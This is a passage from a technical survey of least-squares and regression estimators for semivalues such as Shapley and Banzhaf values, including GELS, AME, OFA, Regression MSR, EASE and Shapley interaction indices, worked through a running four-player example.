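Economists had already studied this family of regressions. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, introduced what amounts to KernelSHAP's constrained problem with any nonnegative weights μ(s) that depend on coalition size. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, describe the solutions in terms of excesses. A coalition's excess is its value minus the sum of its members' scores, and a least square value minimizes the weighted variance of the excesses among all scores that satisfy efficiency.

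Ruiz and colleagues also worked out how these values relate to semivalues. Take a semivalue with weights $p_s$ and set $\mu(s) = p_{s-1} + p_s$. The least square value is then

$$\xi_i = \phi_i + \frac1n\Big(v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_j \phi_j\Big).$$

The regression therefore recovers the semivalue up to a constant shared by all players. With the Shapley weights, μ is proportional to the Shapley kernel and the constant is zero. For the weighted Banzhaf value with w = 3/4, the scores in the running example add up to 137.25 instead of 78, so the regression lowers each by 14.8 and returns 31.5, 25.5, 10.5 and 10.5.

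Replacing v(N) − v(∅) in the constraint with the semivalue's own total would make the solution exact, but that total is unknown. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) proves that every linear value, a class that includes all semivalues, solves some least-squares problem under linear constraints. But to use such a problem for estimation, we need to be able to write down its constraints without already knowing the answer.

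### GELS, which adds a dummy player

*Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares* (Li and Yu, 2024) introduces the Generic Estimator based on Least Squares (GELS), which determines the constant by adding a dummy player that never changes v. The dummy's true score is zero, so the score the regression gives it must be the constant. Subtracting that constant from the other players' scores gives their semivalues.

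In the enlarged game, the right weight for a coalition of size s is $p_{s-1}$, for s from 1 to n. GELS draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights and records the average of v over the sampled coalitions that contain each player. The estimate for player i is

$$\hat\phi_i = c\,\big(\bar v_i-\bar v_{\text{dummy}}\big), \qquad c=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom ns p_s .$$

For Banzhaf values in the running example, the 30 coalitions of the five players that are neither empty nor full are equally likely. The average of v is 9.2 over the coalitions that include player 1 and −1.2 over those that include the dummy. The constant c is 15/8, so the estimate is (15/8)(9.2 + 1.2) = 19.5, which matches player 1's Banzhaf value. When only the ranking matters, the dummy is unnecessary, and Li and Yu offer a simpler version called GELS-R.

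Li and Yu prove that, for a fixed error and failure probability, GELS needs on the order of n log n evaluations for the Banzhaf value and for Beta Shapley values with both parameters above 1, compared with n² log n for plain Monte Carlo. If either Beta parameter equals 1, the bound for GELS grows by a factor of up to (log n)².

Despite its name, GELS does not solve a regression on the sampled rows. Like MSR, it uses averages of v, so its estimates are noisy even for an additive game. Noise in the dummy's average also shifts all n scores together. Li and Yu show that their version for Shapley values, with paired sampling, is the same as Covert and Lee's unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. Subtracting v(∅) from every target and solving the enlarged regression on the sampled rows would give exact values for additive games, given enough rows. GELS has the advantage of storing only about n numbers,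 while KernelSHAP needs an n-by-n matrix, which matters when the players are thousands of training examples.

### AME, which rescales the regressors

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, removed the correlation itself. They call their score the average marginal effect (AME). It is the semivalue obtained by drawing w from a chosen distribution, and their regression replaces the presence of player i with

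$$X_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac1w & \text{if } i\in S,\\[6pt] -\dfrac1{1-w} & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

For any given w, the mean of $X_i$ is w(1/w) − (1 − w)/(1 − w) = 0. Since this mean no longer varies with w, the columns remain uncorrelated even when w changes from one coalition to the next. The average of $X_i v$ at a given w is the weighted Banzhaf value, and averaging over w gives the semivalue. The regression slope is this average divided by the variance of $X_i$,

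$$V=\mathbb E\left[\frac1{w(1-w)}\right],$$

so multiplying the slope by V gives the score.

The method requires V to be finite, so w can only rarely be close to 0 or 1. V is 4 for the Banzhaf value and 6 for Beta(2,2), but infinite for the Shapley value and for every other Beta Shapley value with a parameter of 1 or less. To estimate Shapley values, Lin and colleagues restrict w to the range from ε to 1 − ε. If v lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when a player joins, this restriction moves the vector of scores by at most $4\varepsilon+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.32, which is large when all the scores add up to at most 1. The actual shift can be much smaller, as in the running example, where player 1's score changes only from 27 to 26.7.

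AME's main attraction is that its regression has no constraint, so it works with the LASSO, a form of least squares that sets small coefficients to zero. Lin and colleagues prove that on the order of k log n evaluations are enough if only k of the n players have nonzero scores and w stays away from 0 and 1. This can be fewer evaluations than players. In one test, they planted 50 poisoned images among 50,000 training images, fine-tuned about 18,700 models on random subsets, and added a filter against false positives. Of the images they flagged, 97.5% were poisoned, and they found 87.1% of the poisoned images. On small problems with few influential players, a variant of AME also estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP at low budgets. KernelSHAP had slightly lower error on a digit-recognition dataset with more than 50 evaluations per player.

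Without sparsity, the rescaling is a disadvantage. When w varies, an additive function of the presences is not linear in the $X_i$, because each coefficient would have to change with w. The AME regression therefore does not fit even an additive game perfectly, and its estimates have some sampling noise, whereas KernelSHAP would be exact.

### One sample for every semivalue

The best semivalue for a task is hard to know in advance, so a practitioner may want to compare several without running new evaluations for each. The simplest way is to sample marginal contributions for one semivalue, with weights $q_s$, and multiply each by $p_s/q_s$ to estimate another with weights $p_s$. In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu call these ratios amplifying factors. If $C$ is the largest ratio, the reweighted estimate needs $C^2$ times as many samples under their error bound.

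The effect depends on which samples are reused. With 24 players, the largest reweighting factor is only 3.9 when Shapley samples are reused for Banzhaf values, but when Banzhaf samples are reused for Shapley values, a marginal contribution to the empty coalition gets a factor of $2^{23}/24$, or about 350,000. Banzhaf sampling picks that coalition about once in eight million draws, and the estimate jumps when it does.

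Li and Yu's One-Sample-Fits-All (OFA) estimator avoids these factors by keeping separate averages for each coalition size. It relies on the identity

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}p_s\,\big(\bar v_i^{+}(s+1)-\bar v_i^{-}(s)\big),$$

where $\bar v_i^{+}(s+1)$ is the mean of v over coalitions of size s + 1 with player i, and $\bar v_i^{-}(s)$ is the mean over coalitions of size s without i. The weights add up to 1, so none can be large. Each evaluation updates one mean for every player, and the means do not depend on the semivalue. For player 1 of the running example, the four differences are −6, 6, 18 and 90, the same averages that gave the Shapley value earlier. Weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 turn them into the Banzhaf value, and weights of 20/35, 10/35, 4/35 and 1/35 into the Beta(4,1) value of 2.9.

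OFA evaluates every coalition of size 0, 1, n − 1 or n. It samples the other sizes with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, which minimizes the error bound averaged over all semivalues. Li and Yu prove that OFA, using the same sample for each, needs on the order of n log n evaluations for every Beta Shapley value with both parameters at least 1, including the Shapley value. For weighted Banzhaf values, the bound is $n^{3/2}\log n$, because these values concentrate on a narrow range of sizes that OFA does not oversample. A second version, OFA-S, tunes the sampling to one semivalue and lowers the bound to n log n.

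Li and Yu also connect semivalues to datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel is a linear function that predicts a trained model's output from the list of training examples it saw. Fitting one is an ordinary regression with an intercept. If the weights for sizes 1 to n − 1 are $p_{s-1}+p_s$, the coefficients equal the semivalue plus a constant, as in the mixture example. When people use datamodels to find training examples similar to a given one, only differences between coefficients matter, so the constant has no effect. The OFA means can therefore be used in place of a whole family of datamodels.

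### How the regression methods fared

Li and Yu tested GELS on data valuation with 24 training points, few enough to compute exact values. For Beta(2,2), GELS and GELS-R converged fastest, ahead of AME. For Banzhaf values, GELS had larger errors than MSR, though it ranked the players about as well. For Shapley values, even the specialized version of GELS could be slower than KernelSHAP.

Witter and colleagues ran a broader comparison on feature attribution, covering twelve Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values. The table gives mean relative squared errors on datasets with at least 30 features, using 40n evaluations. ARM separately samples coalitions with and without each player, using probabilities matched to the semivalue. WeightedSHAP averages marginal contributions separately for each coalition size. Weighted sampling lift samples marginal contributions as for the Shapley value, then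 reweights them.

| Estimator | Shapley | Beta(4,4) | Weighted Banzhaf, 0.7 | Weighted Banzhaf, 0.9 | Mean of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELS | 0.254 | 0.148 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.124 |
| ARM | 0.154 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Weighted sampling lift | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.219 | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| OFA | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.236 | 1.66 | 0.455 |

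GELS, the only method here derived from a regression, had a larger mean error than ARM for all twelve semivalues. For Shapley values, its error was about 95 times that of WeightedSHAP. GELS did better than both methods based on marginal contributions when w was 0.7 or 0.9. Amplifying factors probably explain part of weighted sampling lift's worse result. With 79 players and w = 0.9, the largest factor is about 12, while GELS and ARM draw coalitions that suit the semivalue.

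OFA did much worse here than in Li and Yu's tests, where it was the most accurate method for reusing one sample across semivalues. Those tests allowed up to 20,000 evaluations per player on the 24-player problems, while Witter and colleagues allowed 40. That leaves roughly 40 coalitions of each size, so the separate means are noisy. Some very bad runs also raised the mean to 1.66, since the median was only 0.11.

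These results are stronger evidence against GELS than against additive fits in general. With the same budget, Linear MSR, Witter and colleagues' corrected linear fit, had a mean error of 0.0008 over the twelve semivalues.

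## Using a fitted model to correct a sampling estimate

The regressions discussed so far work only if their solution is the semivalue or something close to it, which is why GELS adds a dummy player and AME rescales its columns. Witter and colleagues' Regression MSR drops this requirement. Its regression only has to predict v well, and a sampling step corrects the prediction's errors.

### A model plus a correction

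Semivalues are linear, so a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's scores in each. For any function f on coalitions, therefore,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f).$$

If f is simple enough, we can compute its semivalues exactly, with no further evaluations of v. Only the leftover game v − f needs sampling, and Regression MSR applies the general MSR formula to it:

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{\text{sampled }S}\frac{a_i(S)}{D(S)}\,\big[v(S)-f(S)\big],\qquad a_i(S)=\begin{cases}p_{|S|-1} & \text{if } i\in S,\\ -p_{|S|} & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

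Suppose that in the running example f has the right coefficients for players 1 and 2 and their pair, but lacks the four-player term. The Banzhaf values of f are 12, 6, 0 and 0. The leftover game is worth 60 for the full coalition and 0 for every other coalition, so its Banzhaf value is 7.5 for each player. Adding this to the values of f gives the correct totals of 19.5, 13.5, 7.5 and 7.5.

Once f is fixed, the first term of the formula is not random, so the variance depends on (v − f)², whereas the variance of MSR depends on v². With m uniform draws, the variance of player 1's estimate is about 844/m with this f and 1,564/m without it. An intercept in f also absorbs the constant shifts that can ruin estimates from the general MSR formula.

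*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) presents an earlier method based on this idea, ControlSHAP, which uses sampling to estimate Shapley values for both the model and a Taylor approximation of it. The approximation's exact Shapley values are available, so its sampling error can be computed and used to correct the model's estimate. With the ideal correction factor, this removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. Regression MSR instead fits its approximation to the sampled values of v, so it doesn't need the model's derivatives.

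### Why the fit and the correction need different samples

If f is fitted to the same coalitions later used to correct it, the correction is too small. In the extreme case, a tree ensemble reproduces every sampled value exactly, so the residuals and the correction are all zero, however wrong f is on the other coalitions.

Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting evaluations:

1. Draw m coalitions from D, evaluate v on them, and split them into k equal folds.
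2. For each fold, fit f to the coalitions in the other folds and compute its semivalues exactly.
3. Correct those semivalues with the residuals from the held-out fold.
4. Average the k estimates.

Each f is fitted without the held-out fold that corrects it, so f can be treated as a fixed function with respect to that fold. The correction therefore equals φ(v − f) on average, and the estimate is unbiased. Witter and colleagues use ten folds, so each model trains on 90% of the sample.

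Their code samples without replacement when there are fewer than 50 players, which requires an adjustment. The held-out coalitions are then always ones that f was not fitted to, and their residuals tend to be larger than the average over all coalitions. The code therefore counts each training residual once and uses the held-out residuals to represent only the coalitions outside the training set. If there are 100 coalitions of some size, with 36 in the training folds and 4 held out, each held-out residual counts 16 times, because the 4 represent the 64 coalitions outside the training folds.

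The recommended sampling law is

$$D(S)\propto\sqrt{p_{|S|}^2\Big(1-\frac{|S|}{n}\Big)+p_{|S|-1}^2\,\frac{|S|}{n}}.$$

Under this distribution, the error bound is proportional to the expected squared loss that f minimizes in training. For Banzhaf values the distribution is uniform. With $m\ge k^2n/(\epsilon\delta)$ independent draws, the squared error is at most 4ε times the average squared misfit of the worst of the k models, with probability at least 1 − δ. Kernel Banzhaf's bound has the same form, but its misfit is that of an additive function, while here f can be any model. The factor k², which comes from bounding each fold separately, makes the bound very loose for ten folds, but the experiments show no sign of such a penalty.

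### KernelSHAP as a special case

For Shapley values and an additive f, the correction can vanish for a better reason. The Shapley weights satisfy $s\,p_{s-1}=(n-s)\,p_s$ for sizes 1 to n − 1, so for a coalition S of size s

$$a_i(S)=(p_{s-1}+p_s)\Big(\mathbf 1[i\in S]-\frac sn\Big).$$

The factor $p_{s-1}+p_s$ is the Shapley kernel, up to a constant. The solution to KernelSHAP's constrained regression makes the kernel-weighted residuals, multiplied by $\mathbf 1[i\in S]-s/n$, sum to zero for every player $i$. This sum is the correction, so if we fit an additive $f$ this way and reuse the whole sample to correct it, the correction is zero and the regression coefficients are the final estimates.

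Witter and colleagues state the result for Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025. Leverage SHAP solves KernelSHAP's regression on coalitions drawn by leverage score, so every coalition size from 1 to n − 1 is equally likely. For Shapley values, Leverage SHAP differs from Linear MSR (Regression MSR with an additive f) only in cross-fitting.

For most other semivalues, the correction is not zero, and it makes up for the regression's error. In the running example, the least-squares fit for the weighted Banzhaf value with w = 3/4 left every score 14.8 too low. The correction, when computed over all 16 coalitions, adds 14.8 to each score.

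### Trees as the fitted model

The model f need not be additive, since it only has to predict v and have computable semivalues. Tree MSR fits XGBoost trees whose inputs indicate which players are present. Fast algorithms for the Shapley and Banzhaf values of trees already existed, but they ignore players that a path through the tree does not use. This gives correct results for those two values, but not for every semivalue.

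The algorithm in Witter and colleagues handles all of them by treating each leaf as a small game. Suppose a leaf adds ℓ to the prediction when a particular players are present and b others are absent. Each of the a players then gets

$$\ell\sum_{j=0}^{n-a-b}\binom{n-a-b}{j}\,p_{a+j-1},$$

each of the b players gets the same expression with a minus sign and $p_{a+j}$ in place of $p_{a+j-1}$, and everyone else gets zero. A leaf worth 60 that requires all four players of the running example gives each of them $60\,p_3$, which is 15 under the Shapley weights and 7.5 under the Banzhaf weights. Summing over all leaves gives the exact semivalues of the model.

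### Accuracy in experiments

Witter and colleagues tested both versions on eight tabular datasets with 12 to 101 features. The table gives the mean relative squared error for Shapley values with a budget of 40n. Permutation SHAP averages marginal contributions along random orderings of the players.

| Estimator | Mean error | Multiple of Tree MSR's error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1 |
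| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 3.4 |
| Linear MSR | 0.00054 | 4.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 6.5 |
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 11 |

Results on individual datasets vary widely around these averages. Tree MSR's error was about 280 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on a health survey but only 1.1 times lower on a synthetic dataset, and it was higher on real-estate prices, though both errors there were tiny. The four larger datasets use random forests to define v, which favors a tree-based f. The other four use neural networks, yet Tree MSR's error was still about 31 times lower on the Adult census data and about three times lower on two others.

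The gains look larger for other semivalues. On the larger datasets, Tree MSR's error was 0.00015 when averaged over the twelve Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values from the earlier comparison, 390 times lower than that of WeightedSHAP, the best earlier method. On the smaller datasets, with neural networks, it was 243 times lower. The additive version's error was already 70 times lower than WeightedSHAP's on the larger datasets, so the correction matters more here than the trees do.

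The figure of 390 also depends on which methods were compared, and Kernel Banzhaf was not among them. For Banzhaf values, Linear MSR without cross-fitting is nearly the same as Kernel Banzhaf, and its error was only about twice that of Tree MSR.

Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP at low budgets because trees need data to fit well. How many evaluations it needs to outperform KernelSHAP depends on how well trees fit the game. Linear MSR does well at low budgets but levels off once the additive fit is as good as it can get, while Tree MSR continues to improve.

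Cross-fitting made Tree MSR more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and semivalue. Without it, the error was typically 1.8 times larger, but the method ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster because it trained one model instead of ten. For Linear MSR, cross-fitting improved accuracy in only 53 of the 112 combinations, so there is little reason to use it unless unbiasedness matters.

A separate benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* isolates the effect of the correction by including boosted trees with and without it, at roughly 100n evaluations. The table gives mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row.

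| Game | Players | Trees alone | Regression MSR | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Synthetic, IL60 | 60 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
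| Synthetic, CG60 | 60 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Health survey | 79 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crime | 101 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The correction lowered the error in every game, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. It also raised the number of games in which the trees beat Leverage SHAP from one (real estate) to six of the eight. An uncorrected model can stay wrong even with unlimited samples, because the trees may not be able to represent v. The breast-cancer result conflicts with that of Witter and colleagues, who found Tree MSR about three times more accurate than Leverage SHAP on their version of the task, so the ranking on any single dataset is weak evidence.

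*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Regression MSR to divide a measure of confounding in causal inference among the covariates. The ProxySHAP method applies the same correction to interaction scores.

### One error formula for averages and regressions

KernelSHAP is not the only estimator with a hidden correction. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, by Liu, Lee, Zhang and Tang, shows that the error of many estimators has the form

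$$\hat\phi_i-\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{\text{sampled }S}\Big(\frac{a_i(S)}{D(S)}\big[v(S)-h(S)\big]-\phi_i(v-h)\Big)+\text{remainder}.$$

The function h is a surrogate, an approximation of v that each estimator uses explicitly or implicitly. In Regression MSR, h is the fitted model, and in the general MSR formula, h is zero. In a least-squares estimator, h is the function that the regression would fit if it included every coalition. Estimators that average v within groups of coalitions also use a surrogate, which for Banzhaf values is the mean of v in each group.

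The average of the bracketed terms is the leading error. Its mean square is 1/m times the variance of a single term, so to first order an estimator's accuracy depends only on the sampling law D and the surrogate h. Here is that variance for player 1's Banzhaf value in the running example, with uniform sampling and no pairing:

| Estimator | Working surrogate | Variance of one term |
|---|---|---|
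| General MSR formula | Zero | 1,564 |
| Wang and Jia's difference of averages | One mean with player 1, one without | 1,508 |
| Additive regression with an intercept | Best additive fit | 1,213 |
| Regression with pair terms | Best pairwise fit | 281 |
| Separate means for each size, as in OFA | One mean per size, with and without player 1 | 240 |

Wang and Jia's version barely improves on the general formula here because the average of v is small. The separate means do best because the large four-player term appears at only one coalition size. But the table leaves out the noise that hurts OFA at small budgets, because that noise belongs to the remainder.

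The leading error is a useful guide only if the remainder is small at realistic budgets. For Shapley values, Liu, Lee, Zhang and Tang prove that a sample on the order of n log n is enough for OFA, n log² n for Leverage SHAP and n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, assuming that v is bounded and the leading error does not vanish. These samples are much smaller than $2^n$, but not always small compared with actual budgets. With 100 players, n log⁴ n is about 450n, ignoring the unknown constant, while the experiments above used 40n to 100n. The formula may well be accurate with smaller samples, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

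### Choosing the sampling law and the model together

If D and h determine the error, we can choose both to minimize it. The best choice of D depends on what we know about v. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) assume only an upper bound on |v|. They prove that, under this assumption, the D that Regression MSR uses minimizes their bound on the number of evaluations. For Shapley values, OFA uses the same D. They also tighten the bound from order n log(n/δ) to order n log(1/δ) for a fixed error.

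Their algorithm, Adalina, keeps this law and instead adapts to the game by learning, as it samples, a function whose semivalues are all zero, such as a constant, and subtracting it from v. This lowers the variance without changing the scores, and Adalina doesn't have to compute the semivalues of a fitted model. It needs memory for only about n numbers.

The Efficiency-Aware Surrogate-adjusted Estimator (EASE), which Liu, Lee, Zhang and Tang propose, adapts the sampling law too. It spends 20% of the budget on a pilot sample drawn from the law Regression MSR uses. It then alternates three times between fitting a surrogate and updating the law. With one surrogate for all players, the best law that treats coalitions of equal size alike is

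$$D_{\text{new}}(S)\propto D_{\text{MSR}}(S)\times r_{|S|},$$

where $D_{\text{MSR}}$ is Regression MSR's law and $r_s$ is the root-mean-square residual over coalitions of size s. EASE therefore samples more heavily where the surrogate fits badly. In the running example, a surrogate that lacks only the four-player term has no residual except at the full coalition, so nearly all further draws would go there.

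EASE uses the rest of the budget to sample coalitions from the new distribution, then computes the final estimate by cross-fitting, as Regression MSR does. To train the surrogate, Regression MSR minimizes the plain squared error over the sampled coalitions, whereas EASE minimizes an estimate of the leading error, so it gives more weight to residuals that the correction would magnify.

*ShapleyOG* (2026) notes that the usual sampling schemes for Shapley values do not use observed values of v and distinguish coalitions at most by size. EASE uses observed values but still distinguishes coalitions at most by size, so it cannot learn, for example, that coalitions containing one particular player are harder to predict than others of the same size.

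In tests on synthetic games with 40 players, EASE had lower error than Regression MSR and OFA at every budget when it used the same class of surrogate as the method it was compared with. Most of the variation in these games came from groups of three or more players. The gap between EASE and Regression MSR narrowed as single players and pairs accounted for more of the variation. Two versions of EASE were the most accurate methods for Shapley and Beta Shapley values, but some specialized estimators did better for weighted Banzhaf values.

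A richer surrogate did not always help. One version of EASE uses an additive function with two extra terms for coalition size. The other lets each player's effect vary with coalition size, which takes on the order of n² coefficients. The two were about equally accurate with 40 players, but the richer one was less accurate with 80 and 160, when the budget per player was smaller.

In all six real-data benchmarks, the simpler version had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200n evaluations. The gains were clearest for image patches and for a data-valuation task in which the players are the 50 US states. In that task, v measures how well a model trained on census records from some of the states predicts incomes in Pennsylvania. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for this task, so the reference values are estimates from OFA with 4,000n evaluations.

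On three tabular feature-attribution tasks, EASE was only slightly better than Regression MSR. The sampling distributions it learned suggest why. For these tasks, the learned distribution of coalition sizes was at most 0.07 from uniform in total variation distance (the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other), compared with 0.46 for the state data. The residuals in the tabular tasks were about equally large at every coalition size, so there was little to gain from allocating samples differently.

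## Interaction indices and how they differ

In the running example, the discrete derivative of the pair {1,2} is 36 when at most one of players 3 and 4 is present and 96 when both are. An interaction index combines a group's discrete derivatives into one score. The three main indices score this pair at 46, 51 and 56.

### Two averages of the discrete derivative

The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Banzhaf interaction index average a group's discrete derivatives over all coalitions of the other players. They use the same kinds of weights as the Shapley and Banzhaf values:

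$$\text{SII}(T)=\frac{1}{n-|T|+1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus T}\binom{n-|T|}{|S|}^{-1}\Delta_T(S),\qquad \text{BII}(T)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|T|}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus T}\Delta_T(S).$$

If T is a single player, the formulas reduce to the Shapley and Banzhaf values. For the pair {1,2}, the average derivatives at sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 36, 36 and 96, and SII is their mean, 168/3 = 56. The Banzhaf score is the mean over the four coalitions, (36 + 36 + 36 + 96)/4 = 51.

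Guillermo Owen introduced the pairwise version of SII in 1972. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it to larger groups, and Marc Roubens introduced the Banzhaf version. To interpret scores for larger groups, Fujimoto and colleagues describe the derivative of a triple as the change in a pair's joint effect when the third player joins. A score of zero therefore means only that the players' simultaneous interaction averages out to zero, and they may still interact.

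Both indices are simpler in terms of Möbius coefficients. The discrete derivative $\Delta_T(S)$ is the sum of m(U) over all groups U that consist of T and some members of S. So the coefficient of a larger group U counts toward T's score only when the rest of U is present. If each other player is present independently with probability x, this happens with probability $x^{|U|-|T|}$. Setting x to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf index, and averaging over all x from 0 to 1 gives SII. The result is a pair of formulas that appear in Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*:

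$$\text{SII}(T)=\sum_{U\supseteq T}\frac{m(U)}{|U|-|T|+1},\qquad \text{BII}(T)=\sum_{U\supseteq T}\frac{m(U)}{2^{|U|-|T|}}.$$

In the running example, SII adds a third of the four-player coefficient of 60 to each pair's score, and the Banzhaf index adds a quarter. The pair {1,2} scores 36 + 20 = 56 under SII and 36 + 15 = 51 under the Banzhaf index. Every other pair scores 20 under SII and 15 under the Banzhaf index.

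Other weights give other indices. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) work with the whole class of these indices and list applications including data valuation, language models, hyperparameter tuning and models that match images to text.

### Four axioms, many indices

Part of the Shapley value's appeal is that four axioms determine it uniquely. All four extend to scores for groups of up to k players. For a game with v(∅) = 0, they are:

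- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each game.
- Symmetry: relabeling the players relabels the scores and changes nothing else.
- Dummy: a player who adds the same amount to every coalition scores that amount, and every larger group that includes this player scores zero.
- Efficiency: the scores of all groups of one to k players add up to v(N).

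To see why these no longer determine a unique index, take a game with a single nonzero Möbius coefficient c, which belongs to a group U of u players. By linearity, an index's scores on such games determine its scores on all games. The dummy axiom gives zero to every group that includes someone outside U. Symmetry gives the same score, a, to every member of U and the same score, b, to every pair within U. With k = 2, efficiency then requires

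$$u\,a+\frac{u(u-1)}{2}\,b=c.$$

If k is 1, there are no pair scores, so a = c/u, which is the Shapley value. If k is 2, there is one equation for the two unknowns, a and b. For the four-player term of the running example, the equation is 4a + 6b = 60, and one solution is a = 15 and b = 0. Giving every player their Shapley value and every pair a score of zero satisfies all four axioms, although these scores contain no information about interactions.

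If an interaction index satisfies the four axioms, splitting each group's score evenly among its members gives a rule for single players that also satisfies them, so that rule must be the Shapley value. These efficient indices therefore assign each player the same total credit and differ only in how much of it they assign to the player alone and how much to the player's groups.

### Recursion, which leads to SII

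*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) added a recursive axiom to single out one index. For a pair, this axiom sets the interaction of players 1 and 2 equal to player 1's score when player 2 is always present minus player 1's score when player 2 is absent. In the running example, with player 2 always present, player 1 has a coefficient of −6 + 36 = 30 alone and shares the 60 with players 3 and 4, so its Shapley value is 30 + 20 = 50. With player 2 absent, player 1's Shapley value is −6. The difference, 56, is the pair's SII score.

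Fumagalli and colleagues describe the pairwise recursion in another way that resembles the discrete derivative. The interaction index of players 1 and 2 is the Shapley value of the two merged into one player, minus each original player's Shapley value in the game without the other. This gives 38 − (−6) − (−12) = 56 again.

The recursion determines the scores of all larger groups from those of single players. If the single-player scores are Shapley values, the result is SII. To get the Banzhaf interaction index, Roubens and Grabisch replaced efficiency with 2-efficiency, which requires two players' scores to add up to the score of the player formed by merging them. For example, players 3 and 4 each have a Banzhaf value of 7.5, and the merged player has a Banzhaf value of 15.

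Efficiency in their theorem applies only to single players. The Shapley values already add up to v(N), so for efficiency to cover interactions as well, the interaction scores would have to add up to zero. In the running example, the pair scores add up to 56 + 5 × 20 = 156.

Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is less natural than the others because it mainly serves to extend uniqueness from single players to groups. Fujimoto and colleagues had already called it "tailor-made" and found a more intuitive replacement. They call a group a partnership if its members have no effect unless all of them are present. Such a group behaves like one player, so its interaction score should equal that player's value. Players 3 and 4 are a partnership. When merged into one player, they split the coefficient of 60 three ways with players 1 and 2, so their joint Shapley value is 20, which is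 also the pair's SII score. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom, given linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships.

This is a better argument for SII than the recursion, though it still depends on how one thinks about partnerships. If a partnership's score must instead be a fixed multiple of any one member's score, the same paper shows that the result is the chaining interaction index. This index counts a share |T|/|U| of each coefficient and gives the pair {1,2} a score of 66.

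### Restoring efficiency with k-SII

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced an efficient version of SII, now known as k-SII. It keeps the SII scores of groups of size k and adjusts those of smaller groups:

$$\Phi_k(T)=\sum_{\substack{U\supseteq T\\ |U|\le k}}B_{|U|-|T|}\;\text{SII}(U).$$

The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, which start 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. With k = 2, each player's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its SII scores with every other player. Scott Lundberg and colleagues had already used this pairwise version for tree models in 2020.

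The Bernoulli numbers appear because each new order must leave the total unchanged. Suppose the scores are efficient up to order k − 1. Adding a group of size k raises the total by its SII score, so the corrections to its smaller subgroups must cancel this amount. If a subgroup that lacks j of the k players receives $B_j$ times the score, the condition is

$$1+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\binom{k}{j}B_j=0.$$

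For k = 2 this is 1 + 2B₁ = 0, so B₁ = −1/2. For k = 3 it is 1 + 3B₁ + 3B₂ = 0, so B₂ = 1/6. Grabisch and colleagues had used the same numbers to recover Möbius coefficients from SII scores. Their formula is the one above without the limit on the size of U, so k-SII truncates it. When k = n, nothing is left out, so k-SII returns the Möbius coefficients.

The running example shows how the scores change along the way.

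| Group | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 27 | −21 | −6 | −6 |
| {2} | 21 | −27 | −12 | −12 |
| {3} and {4}, each | 15 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | | 56 | 26 | 36 |
| Each other pair | | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Each triple | | | 30 | 0 |
| All four players | | | | 60 |
| Sum | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

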